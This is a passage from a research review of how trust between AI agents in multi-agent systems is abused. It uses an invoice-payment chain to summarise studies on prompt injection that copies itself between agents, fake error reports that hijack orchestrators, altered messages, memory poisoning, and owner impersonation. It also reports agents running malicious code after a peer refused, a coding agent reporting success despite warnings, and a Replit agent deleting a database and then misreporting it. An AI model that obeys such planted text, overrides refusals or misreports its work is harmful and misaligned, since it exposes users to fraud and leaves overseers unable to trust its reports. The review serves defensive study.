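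Hiding the labels had the most consistent benefits. It improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures in each of three harnesses), but lowered terminal harm only under OpenClaw. The check before acting improved six of eight measures under OpenCode and Pi, but raised the average time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. It worsened six of eight measures under OpenClaw, which Mao and colleagues link to how little evidence that harness returned to the orchestrator. A safer answer was visible in only 20.0% of tasks across OpenClaw's four systems, compared with 65.6% under OpenCode.

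### When a label deserves some weight

Hiding every label also discards useful information. A stronger model's answer is often better, and companies reasonably save expensive models for the steps that need them. *Belief in Authority* (2026) notes that several earlier studies reported better performance after giving agents authoritative roles but did not consider how the roles might bias the other agents.

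Suppose two checkers decide whether an invoice matches an order. The stronger one is right 90% of the time, the weaker one 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the stronger checker is right in about 79% of cases (0.9 × 0.3, divided by the sum of 0.9 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.7). Without other evidence, the payer should accept its answer. If the labels showing which checker is stronger are swapped in one case out of five, the checker labeled as stronger is right in about 68% of disagreements, so the label still helps. The calculation fails if an attacker chooses the labels, because the attacker will label the source of the false answer as stronger.

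The label also has to be relevant to the question. Models in the study by Khan and colleagues took some account of relevance, choosing the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health but only 19% when it was about computer vision. Choi and colleagues found less sensitivity to relevance when they gave agents professional roles. On medical questions, agents followed a "doctor" in 52% of disagreements and a general "assistant" in 64%. The doctor's title was a poor guide to ability anyway, since the doctor and the assistant each answered about 80% of the questions correctly alone.

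An agent can reasonably defer to another agent's label when someone has verified it, agents with that label have a measured record on similar work, and a mistake would be easy to reverse. These conditions could justify relying on a stronger model to read a blurred invoice, but not letting it change a supplier's bank account, because skill at reading is no evidence that the new account belongs to the supplier.

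### Approvals that depend on other approvals

An approval applies to the work rather than to the agent that did it. An attacker may forge one, but a genuine approval can also mislead if the next agent overestimates how much checking it involved. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes two such problems in a catalog of threats. A generative model proposed the threats and an expert reviewed them, so the catalog lists possible threats but does not measure how often they occur.

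The first problem is that an agent treats another agent's confidence score as independent validation. Suppose the reader sends the checker an account number with 97% confidence. If the forged invoice was clearly printed, the reader can justifiably be confident that it copied the number correctly. But the checker may take the score as a sign that the account is genuine, even though nobody has compared it with the company's records.

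Confidence scores can influence the next agent. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), researchers trained agents to use one another's confidence scores. Replacing the scores with random ones misled the receiving agent. When the researchers instead marked the score as unavailable, the agent judged the content and kept its accuracy. Agents without this training might respond differently.

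Leaving out all signs of doubt can also make a doubtful decision look firm after a handoff, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. An agent that is unsure which of two account numbers is right still has to put one in the payment form, and the completed form looks the same as if the agent had been certain. In the paper's experiments, passing on a signal of uncertainty made the next agent less overconfident with every model tested. However, the researchers consider a single score inadequate because it cannot show why the sender was unsure or what the receiver should do about it. For example, the receiver should check the invoice again if a digit was blurred, but phone the supplier if two account numbers conflict.

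*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that sending a bare trust score to another company is worse than sending no score if the receiver naively trusts it, because the conversation and evidence behind the score stay with the sender. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, though the damage done by random scores is consistent with it.

The other problem in the catalog is circular verification, in which agents rely on one another's checks. The checker might approve a supplier because the reader marked it "verified", when the reader did so only because the checker had approved the supplier's previous invoice. The record then contains two approvals, and each further invoice adds to the apparent evidence, even though neither agent has looked at the account on file.

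The evidence for this problem is less direct. In one TrustFork run, a subagent summarized a web page and obeyed an instruction hidden there to delete a file. The orchestrator sent a second subagent to verify the summary. It read the same page, confirmed the headings and topics, and carried out the same deletion. The two agents' agreement was worth little because both relied on the same bad source, a weakness this case shares with circular checking.

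Similar models may also be less effective at correcting one another. In TrustFork, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the contradicting evidence came from a subagent in the same model family, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family. But the corrector's family may not explain the whole difference, because the orchestrator had consulted the risky subagent first in 61.2% of the same-family cases and only 23.6% of the others.

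*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, warns that agents may agree because they share assumptions or defer to one another. It recommends a check that is less likely to share the agents' errors, such as an automated test or a person with access to the facts. In the invoice chain, the account number already on file would provide such a check.

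## How does a planted instruction pass from one agent to the next?

In the invoice chain, only the reader opens a fraudster's document, so text planted there can affect the checker and the payer only if it survives the handoffs. Published attacks take four main routes. An agent may copy the planted text into its own message. It may turn the text into a summary or an error report, which the next agent treats as information about the job. An intruder may change a message on its way between two honest agents. Or an agent may save the text in a memory that other agents read later. Each route destroys different evidence about where the text came from.

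| Route | What the checker or payer receives | What it can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | The fraudster's words in a colleague's message | That the words began in a stranger's invoice |
| Summary or error report | A new sentence in the reader's words | The invoice's own wording and any signs of forgery |
| Altered message | A message from the expected sender | What the sender really wrote |
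| Shared memory | A stored note, perhaps weeks later | Which agent saved the note and what it had been reading |

### Text that copies itself

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, demonstrated that a planted instruction can spread by getting each agent to copy it, when most research on prompt injection concerned single agents. They built chains in which one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and others, such as a summarizer, an editor and a writer, refined the result. Text planted in the document instructed each agent to abandon its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the whole text in its output. The next agent then received the instructions from another agent in the chain instead of from an outside document. For comparison, the researchers planted a command that asked the first agent to pass an order to the second, without any instruction to keep copying it.

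Researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with attacks meant to spread scams, malware links or manipulated content, comparing text that copied itself between agents with a plain command that did not. When every agent saw the full message history, the self-copying text succeeded 13.92% more often than the plain command against GPT-4o and 209% more often against GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, the self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often than it did with the full history, but the plain command rarely got past the second agent.

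If the agents don't share a history, the planted text reaches the payer only if every earlier agent repeats it. If the reader and the checker each repeat it 80% of the time, it reaches the payer in 64% of attempts (0.8 × 0.8), and less often in a longer chain. With a shared history, the payer sees the invoice's text even if the checker leaves it out.

Copying also gave the agents extra work. Stealing data required at least three agents with different tools to cooperate, and in chains of more than three agents with a shared history, the plain command did better than the self-copying one by an average of 8.48%. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 9%. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or made a mistake, so some of its apparent resistance was due to incompetence. When GPT-4o did obey, it carried out the attacker's task more accurately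 than GPT-3.5.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started with the planted text in its standing instructions. The text reached all 10 agents after about 4.7 turns and all 50 after about 10.7, so reaching five times as many agents took only a little more than twice as long. The number of agents with the text grows almost exponentially at first, because each agent that has it can pass it to another. Growth slows once most agents have it.

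In the same year, Gu and colleagues published *Agent Smith*, a simulated experiment with agents that process images. Its title claims that a single image can jailbreak a million agents, meaning that it makes them ignore their safety training. If the number of affected agents doubles in each round, it takes only 20 rounds to pass a million. Both experiments depend on agents that keep meeting new partners. Agents in the invoice chain have fixed partners, so planted text cannot multiply in this way, although it can still reach the payer.

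### An error report that becomes the next step

A copied command is easy to notice, and most models now resist the familiar ones. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that disguises the command as an error report. An orchestrator uses its subagents' reports of progress and errors to decide what to do next. In the attack, a user asks the system to open a file or web page whose content imitates an error report and makes running a file look like the way to open it. The file-reading agent passes the report on, and the orchestrator treats it as a technical problem and tells another agent to run the file.

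The researchers call this control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next and what it does. They describe it as a confused deputy problem, in which the file-reading agent lends its credibility to a stranger's request. In the invoice chain, the reader might report that there is a problem with the supplier's usual account and that the one on the invoice must be used instead. The checker would see a status report from a fellow agent, with no sign that the "problem" existed only in the supplier's text.

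Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen (with three kinds of orchestrator), Crew AI and MetaGPT. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, but the Gemini models did not work with Crew AI. In the main test, a malicious web page led the system to download a file whose code would give the attacker control of the user's computer. The attack's average success rate was between 45% and 64% in each of the five setups, but individual combinations of model and setup ranged from 2% to 100%. The researchers' averages for AutoGen are lower than the simple means of their model-by-model figures (roughly 67% to 77%), so the range matters more than the exact averages.

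Ordinary planted commands worked at most 1% of the time in the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the code when the user openly asked for it, but it ran the code in 58% to 90% of hijacking attempts. Its safety training evidently covered only the open request. The two cases differ in sender, wording and number of steps, so the comparison does not show which of these made the difference. MetaGPT also failed more often when the attempt began with a web page (45%) than when it began with a file already on the computer (3%).

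Some systems acted even though one of their agents had refused. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a warning not to run it, and the code-executing agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the danger and put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. A refusal protects the system only if it reaches the agent that decides what happens next and that agent treats it as final instead of asking another checker.

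These examples do not show how often systems override a refusal. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a related setting, where the harmful request came from the user in most tests. A model acting as judge sorted each run by which agent objected and whether the others carried on. In every test, a subagent objected and the system continued anyway in less than 5% of runs. Much more often, no agent objected. With Magentic-One, one of the AutoGen orchestrators that Triedman and colleagues also attacked, this happened in 95.0% of runs on a prompt injection benchmark and 79.4% on a benchmark of harmful code.

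Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to narrow instructions. Magentic-One gives its subagents single steps, such as clicking a button, so a subagent cannot see the overall task. On a set of harmful web tasks, no agent objected in 66.4% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30.4% for LangGraph, a framework that assigns larger pieces of work.

The figures give this explanation little support, though it is plausible. LangGraph's planner stopped 52.4% of runs before any subagent started, while Magentic-One's stopped 3.1%. In both systems, subagents stopped about a third of the runs that got past the planner, so the difference came mostly from the planners, not from how much the subagents knew. The payer still illustrates the concern, because "send $48,000 to this account" looks ordinary to an agent that sees nothing else.

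### Does it matter that a fellow agent asks?

In the hijacking attack, the sender and the form of the request change together, so a 2025 experiment with 18 models tried to measure the effect of the sender alone. Seventeen of the models installed and ran a malicious program after direct prompt injection, and 15 did so after retrieving a document with hidden instructions. All 18 did so when another agent that had read such a document passed them the command. The researchers concluded that models apply looser rules to requests from other agents than to requests from people.

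The percentages are the share of models that ran the program at least once, given six prompts and up to three tries at each. Across all pairings of a model with a prompt, requests from another agent succeeded in roughly 82% of cases, direct attacks in 74% and attacks through documents in 58%. The effect was very large for some models. One Llama 4 model resisted every direct and document attack but ran the program for four of the six prompts when the request came from another agent.

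However, the three conditions differ in more than the source of the command. The direct and document attacks surrounded the command with urgent, manipulative text, which may have made the models more likely to refuse, while the other agent sent only the command. The receiving agent also had different standing instructions, which said that other agents would call on it to carry out operations. A fair test would send the same bare command under the same instructions, once from a user and once from an agent. Without that test, the experiment shows that passing a command through another agent can get it past a model's defenses, but not that models trust agents more than people.

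The receiving agents' tools also mattered. At first, these agents could run any command that an ordinary user of the computer could. In a follow-up with three models, the researchers instead gave them a tool that could only test a network connection. None of the agents ran the malicious command, because they extracted the network address they needed and dropped the rest. All three models failed again with another single-purpose tool that could launch other programs.

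More recent models do not automatically believe one another. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested models by having a peer contradict their correct answers without evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up its answer 58% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 51%, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol never did. These tests concern facts rather than commands, so they do not directly contradict the earlier experiment.

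How a report arrives can matter more than the fact that an agent wrote it. In another test, Wang and Mannby delivered the same false report in two ways. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 cases when it came as the result of a subagent's work and in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. An orchestrator that asked for a reader's report may therefore accept it more readily than a checker that merely receives it would.

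### A message altered on the way

A message can be false even when the agents sending and receiving it are honest. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder who can read and manipulate the messages sent to one agent. The intruder controls no agent, tool or database in the system and does not know how the agents are connected. A hostile language model reads the intercepted messages and writes new instructions for that agent, whose replies then influence the other agents.

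The researchers attacked systems that mostly ran on GPT-4o, with two goals. One was to make the whole system refuse to help. The other was to change its result in a specific way, either by altering the answers to multiple-choice questions or adding an unwanted function to a program. They tested two frameworks, four sets of tasks and four networks, and the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every combination.

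In the invoice chain, such an intruder could replace the account number in an approval, although a digital signature would expose the change. The success rates therefore measure how much damage follows once somebody can rewrite messages unnoticed, not how likely somebody is to gain that ability.

### Position and the shape of the network

He and colleagues also compared ways of connecting the agents. In the chain, each agent heard only from the one before it. In the tree, agents in small groups discussed the task and reported to a parent. In the complete network, every agent could talk to every other. In the random network, the connections were random. The table shows success rates with AutoGen.

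| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change answers in biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Change answers in physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Add a function to a program (HumanEval tasks) | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Make the system refuse biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

Answers were easiest to change in the chain. The victim was the second of three agents, so the last agent, which submitted the result, received messages only from the victim. In the other networks, honest agents could supply the right answer. They helped much less against the added function, probably because it did not interfere with the program's main job and gave them nothing to dispute.

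Besides shape, the networks differed in their number of agents, and in the complete and random ones a separate model chose the final answer. The chain and the complete network are the closest comparison because both had three agents. With the other framework, Camel, the gap between them on biology questions shrank from 49 percentage points to about 14. More connections can dilute a false message, but these results don't establish by how much.

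The invoice chain has the same weakness as the chain in these tests. The payer receives messages only from the checker, and the checker receives them only from the reader. A compromised reader can therefore mislead both of the others, and a compromised checker can mislead the payer even if the reader worked correctly. The payer can cause harm on its own because it can send money.

The best safeguard can also shift from one agent to another when the model changes. When Arora and colleagues ran openly harmful tasks on GPT-4o, the planners in LangGraph and OpenAI's framework stopped 78.7% and 87.4% of runs, respectively. With a smaller Qwen model, the planners stopped only 42.5% and 5.5%, but subagents stopped another 37.8% and 59.1%. A company that replaces the model in its orchestrator may therefore change which agent provides the system's main defense without noticing.

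Multi-agent systems did not always complete more harmful tasks than a single agent. On the harmful-code benchmark, a single agent fully completed 62.5% of tasks, compared with 83.7% for Magentic-One and 24.5% for a version of LangGraph without a central orchestrator. On the web tasks, the single agent completed 46% of the harmful tasks, and every multi-agent system tested completed fewer.

Some attacks are possible only when there is more than one agent. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 300 attacks on four-agent teams in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Half put hostile text in the user's request or in material the agents read. The other half change the standing instructions of one or more agents, so that one produces nonsense, two contradict each other, or several work together for the attacker.

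The researchers tested ten models in systems with a central orchestrator, a fixed order of turns, or agents that choose who acts next, and found the systems highly vulnerable. They used only 50 cases for each type of attack, so a success rate near 50% for one model in one arrangement could be off by about 14 percentage points. For planted commands, they gave the agents a simulated harmful tool and counted a call to it as a success. This tests whether an agent will misuse such a tool, but a well-designed payer would not have one.

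*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a case similar to the invoice chain. A compliance agent reads a tool's response that contains an instruction to approve everything and sends an approval to the orchestrator, which forwards it without a second check. The paper's threat model lists 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system: three through the user's input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents, and three through manipulation of the orchestrator.

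In a test system with six agents, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31.2% for all attacks combined. The overall rate depends on the researchers' mix of easy and difficult attacks, so it is not the probability that another company's system would fail. The higher rate for tool outputs suggests that agents that read them deserve particular attention.

### Notes that outlast the task

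The other routes work while a job is in progress, but shared memory can carry planted text into later jobs. Suppose the reader agent saves a note saying that a supplier has changed banks. A month later, the checker agent finds the note while examining a different invoice. It looks like company knowledge, and the invoice it came from may no longer exist. If the software places memories in the system instructions, the fraudster's claim also carries the most authoritative label.

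Planted text has to compete with an agent's other memories to be recalled. In the towns that Lee and Tiwari simulated, an agent recalled the three memories with the best combined scores for relevance, recency and importance. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average of 1.94, and the text stopped spreading after about three turns. The attack therefore had to manipulate the model that rated memories as well as the model that acted on them. When the researchers added a sentence aimed at the rating model, the score rose to 10 and the text reached every agent.

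Chu cites a 2025 method that planted entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with a 98.2% success rate. Chu also cites later work by Xu and colleagues in which planted entries redirected other tasks. For such an attack to work, an agent must later retrieve the planted entry and act on it. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey evaluates attacks that build up across sessions, so researchers have no common measure of how often a planted entry leads to harm weeks later.

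### What newer models still pass on

Most of the rates above come from GPT-4o and other models from 2025 or earlier. In many of the tests, agents could run code freely and no ordinary software could block their actions, so the results show how models behave without other safeguards. A company whose payment software rejects unfamiliar account numbers might lose no money even if planted text had deceived all three agents.

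In a study published in November 2026, Wang and Mannby tested two unmodified products, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on a store of files about fictional events. The agents had to answer questions with two possible answers. The researchers left the genuine record in place and added forged files that supported the wrong answer. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

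Explicit instructions addressed to AI readers failed everywhere the researchers tried them. Forgeries that looked like ordinary records worked much better, especially when a strong model relied on a cheaper one to read the files. Claude Code paired Opus 5 with Haiku 4.5, and Codex paired GPT-5.6-sol with GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows the number of wrong answers out of 180.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads | Strong model relies on weaker one | Strong model relies on an equal |
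|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five combined forgeries | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five combined forgeries | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |

Delegation did little harm when both models were equally strong. The danger came from having a less careful model read the evidence for the orchestrator. But the title's claim that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent is somewhat overstated. With five forgeries, Claude Code made 75 errors when Opus 5 relied on Haiku 4.5, far fewer than the 136 that Haiku made alone. Codex made 99 errors on the same forgeries without any delegation, so a strong model can make many errors even when it reads the evidence itself.

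In Claude Code, some warnings were lost when subagents reported their findings. In the test with five forgeries, Opus 5 noticed the missing evidence of origin in all 180 cases when it read the files itself, but Haiku 4.5 mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the report included the warning (22%) and in 54 of the 84 where it did not (64%). Opus 5 was therefore also partly at fault, since it sometimes accepted the forgery despite the warning. In the test with a single false annotation, reports that omitted the warning did not lead to significantly more errors, so the missing warning cannot be the whole explanation.

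The experiment also prevented a check that an orchestrator might normally make. The researchers took away the Claude Code orchestrator's file tools and instructed the one in Codex to delegate. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent could verify a claim with one search. Wang and Mannby suspect that delegation removes the occasion to check rather than the ability, but they have not tested this separately.

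Careful reading can catch a forgery only if the forgery has a flaw. With both flaws removed from a forged correction, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 175 times out of 180 when it read the files itself and 173 times when it delegated.

In a longer simulated chain, an attacker misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to a third agent. Five different models took the third role, and they repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 trials in which it had been fooled. They had only the report to go on, so this result is weak evidence about their judgment. When the researchers also gave them the original source, the same models made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were still being misled.

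## Has trust between agents been abused in deployed products?

Most of the success rates for planted instructions come from systems researchers built for testing. There is less public evidence about deployed products, and it is of three kinds. In a demonstration, researchers attack a real product in an account or installation they control, which shows that the attack is possible. With an acknowledged vulnerability, the product's maker agrees that there is a flaw and usually fixes it. In an incident, someone outside a test suffers harm. Security firms have published detailed demonstrations of abused handoffs in products from Amazon and ServiceNow. Neither demonstration harmed a customer, and both companies treated the problem as a matter of settings.

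### Borrowing a stronger agent's tools

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a cloud service for building agents. Amazon calls the orchestrator a supervisor and the subagents collaborators. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes a demonstration by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team ran a sample application that Amazon offers for training, in which a supervisor works with three collaborators that forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and reduce peak demand. The attacker was an ordinary user with access to the chat window.

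The researchers used that window to work out which collaborators existed, then got the supervisor to pass their text unchanged to the one they chose. The solar panel agent opened a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker, although it was supposed to open tickets only for solar panel problems it could not resolve automatically. In other attempts, the researchers extracted descriptions of the agents' instructions and tools.

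The attack exploited a collaborator's trust in its supervisor, rather than the supervisor's trust in a collaborator. The supervisor relayed a user's words, and the collaborator acted on them as a task from the supervisor. A collaborator should normally follow its supervisor, so the sender's identity gave it no reason for suspicion. Bedrock also has a mode in which a router sends simple requests straight to a collaborator. The researchers used this mode to extract one agent's tool descriptions without involving the supervisor.

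Two of Bedrock's protections were off during these tests: a first step that screens each user's request, and Guardrails, a separate filter on the agents' inputs and outputs. Turning on the guardrail against prompt attacks stopped every attack in the study. Unit 42 worked with Amazon's security team, confirmed that both protections block the attacks when properly configured, and found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen when a developer leaves an application unprotected, but it provides less evidence about an attacker who keeps adapting to the filter.

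A test attack on ServiceNow's AI agents succeeded even though the protection was on. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find and enlist one another without a developer linking them in advance. The security company AppOmni published the test, which Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research, ran with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One sorted support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records.

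Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and planted an instruction in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator ran the sorting agent on the ticket, the agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where that user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out of the company.

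This closely resembles Hardy's confused deputy. The agents ran with the authority of the administrator who started the job, although the instruction came from someone with almost none. The company had also divided the tools between agents, which should have limited what a deceived ticket sorter could do, but discovery defeated that limit by letting the sorter ask a more powerful agent for help. An invoice chain would have the same weakness if the agent that reads invoices could call on the agent that pays them whenever an invoice seemed to require it.

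Three default settings made this possible. Both language models that customers could choose supported discovery, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable. The attack also required tools that ran without a person approving each action. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello calling the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation. Customers therefore had to find and change the settings themselves.

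### Hostile partners and false owners

In both products, one organization controlled all the agents. Unit 42 considers the danger greater when agents belong to different organizations, and demonstrated it with two of its own agents, which communicated through A2A. One was a financial assistant that worked for the user and could buy shares. The attacker controlled the other, a research assistant that supplied market news.

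The user asked for news, and the financial assistant delegated the request. Before answering, the research assistant sent extra messages in the same session. In one trial, these looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the other, the financial assistant bought 10 shares the user had not ordered. Both times the news summary arrived as expected. The researchers could see the extra exchanges in a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have hidden them.

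Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. Unlike a planted document, a hostile agent can read each reply and adjust its next message. The attack does not exploit a flaw in A2A and could affect any protocol that lets agents hold a continuing conversation. Because the researchers built both agents, their test is weaker evidence about commercial products than the tests on Bedrock and ServiceNow. Unit 42 had not seen the technique in real attacks, and its article includes no response from A2A's maintainers.

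Unit 42 recommends signed agent cards to prevent impersonation, but proof of identity would not have protected the user, because the research assistant could have presented a valid card.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that impersonation was one of the main problems found in a two-week study of live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. Each had a virtual computer, persistent memory and an email account, and talked to people and other agents on Discord, a chat service. Twenty AI researchers used them normally or tried to break them. This was a laboratory demonstration, not a commercial deployment, although the agents could email people outside the experiment.

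One researcher took the display name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, Ash checked the account's permanent ID, saw that it was still the researcher's, and refused again. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicion and accepted the researcher as its owner. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and the researcher changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

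Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. That would help on Discord, but an agent that also works through other services may not have one stable ID to check.

Attacks on Ash also affected other people. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner gave Ash a fabricated accusation against a named person, and Ash emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list. In another case, an outsider persuaded Ash to adopt rules from a document that the outsider could still edit. Ash followed rules the outsider added later, removed people from the Discord server and tried to make other agents shut down. It also sent the document to another agent unprompted. Shapira and colleagues do not report that the other agents obeyed,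 so the case shows an attempt to spread the rules rather than a chain of compromised agents.

Other attempts failed. One agent refused to broadcast a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents. Two agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from someone who falsely claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the email described as stolen, then treated each other's agreement as further support. This circular check could have failed in a real theft, because a thief in control of the account would also have vouched for it.

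Communication between agents also helped. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira carried it out. When the two later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing both of them, and they agreed on a more cautious policy.

Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The study does not show which model resists impersonation better, because the agents faced different attacks. Doug and Mira also carried out most of the file and system commands that one outsider requested. Shapira and colleagues add that the system was at an early stage and that they did not intend to criticize an unfinished product.

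### What counts as insecure communication

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" as the seventh entry (ASI07) in its first top 10 for agentic applications, released on December 9, 2025 (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, defines this risk as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation" in exchanges between agents. An attacker can then alter messages, replay old ones or redirect an agent's goals. In its example, an attacker copies a real agent's description and uses it to register a fake agent, which other agents accept and send their messages to.

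Microsoft summarizes ASI07 more narrowly, as the result of weak authentication or integrity checks. In the Bedrock demonstration, the supervisor did send the message and nobody altered it on the way, so encryption and signatures would have made no difference. The case fits ASI07 only if the category also covers a failure to check what a message means.

Several other entries overlap with ASI07. Agent goal hijack (ASI01) covers planted instructions, including those in another agent's output. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers agents that act with more authority than they should have, which fits the ServiceNow case well. Cascading failures (ASI08) covers a single error that spreads through a chain. Sotiropoulos's example of human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) is much like the invoice chain. An agent influenced by a planted memory reports that a supplier payment meets company policy,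 and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. Counting only ASI07 cases would therefore miss many abused handoffs.

OWASP gives little evidence for ASI07. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list as a response to real events and named a case for six of the ten entries. For ASI07, they wrote that spoofed messages had "misdirected entire clusters", but they named no product, victim or date, so it is unclear whether this happened to a customer or in a test.

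Evidence of agent attacks in general has grown since then. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP's 2026 review of agent security links vulnerabilities, vendor notices and breaches to nearly every category of risk. But none of the article's examples involves one agent abusing another's trust. It describes vulnerabilities in the coding tools Cursor and Codex that affect single agents, and another in software that connects agents to tools through MCP.

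The incidents in the article have other causes too. In March 2026, attackers placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. People downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times during the three hours the backdoored version was available. The attack exploited developers' trust in a software package. In 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a company's production database and falsely reported that nobody could restore it. That incident involved no attacker or second agent.

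A malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp is closer to the problem of trust between agents. Its publisher released 15 clean versions, then added a line of code that sent data out. The server was a tool, not an agent, but its publisher exploited a good record, and an agent with a strong reputation could do the same.

### What the public record leaves out

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often people attempt it or how often it succeeds. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not set out to estimate failure rates. Five of their 16 cases describe attempts that failed, but they did not document every failure. Their study therefore cannot show how often Ash would accept a false owner in a new channel.

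Victims may also fail to recognize an abused handoff. In Unit 42's share purchase, the user saw only the news summary. In the ServiceNow test, the agents worked with the administrator's privileges, so an investigator might first suspect the administrator. If the payer in the invoice chain sends money to a thief, the company may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud because its records may not show what each agent read.

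Some companies do not know which agents they have. Only 37% of organizations have a policy for detecting AI tools that employees use without approval, according to IBM data included in OWASP's review and cited by Help Net Security. New reporting rules will bring some incidents to light. The EU's DORA rules, for example, require financial firms to report a major incident within four hours, though a single diverted payment may be too small to qualify.

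Counts of known vulnerabilities are also hard to interpret. In OWASP's survey, the workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. These numbers may reflect closer scrutiny and more open disclosure as well as more flaws. Of the 53 projects surveyed, 28 are coding agents, and a company's private chain of agents for paying invoices would not appear in such a survey.

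Security firms have a commercial interest in what they publish. Both of Unit 42's articles advertise Palo Alto Networks products that block attacks on agents. On November 19, 2025, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to protect ServiceNow's agents, the same month The Hacker News covered Costello's findings. Software makers have the opposite interest, since they can avoid calling their product faulty by describing a problem as a customer's configuration choice.

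These interests do not make the findings false. Unit 42 reported that Amazon's guardrail stopped its attacks, and AppOmni explained that ServiceNow customers could protect themselves by separating their agents into teams and requiring approval for powerful tools. The greater distortion is probably in which results get published. A firm that tried and failed to turn a product's agents against one another would have little reason to announce it.

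## Can agents be helped to judge which messages to doubt?

A company worried about false approvals can make its payer agent more suspicious or limit what the agent can do if it is deceived. Training on role labels and hiding identity labels are both meant to improve agents' judgment. Developers have also tried warning agents about attacks, scoring their messages, keeping records of their conduct and watching the whole network for an agent that stands out.

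A defense can stop many attacks by stopping many messages, so its success rate means little unless the study also reports how much legitimate work it blocks. The result is also weak if the attackers in the test did not know about the defense, because real attackers adapt. Few studies cover both points well.

### Warnings and false memories

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the downsides of caution. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and a robot engineer. Once normal work had started, they sent a harmful instruction to one of the other five agents, chosen at random. The attack succeeded if any agent then ordered the laboratory robot to carry out a dangerous reaction.

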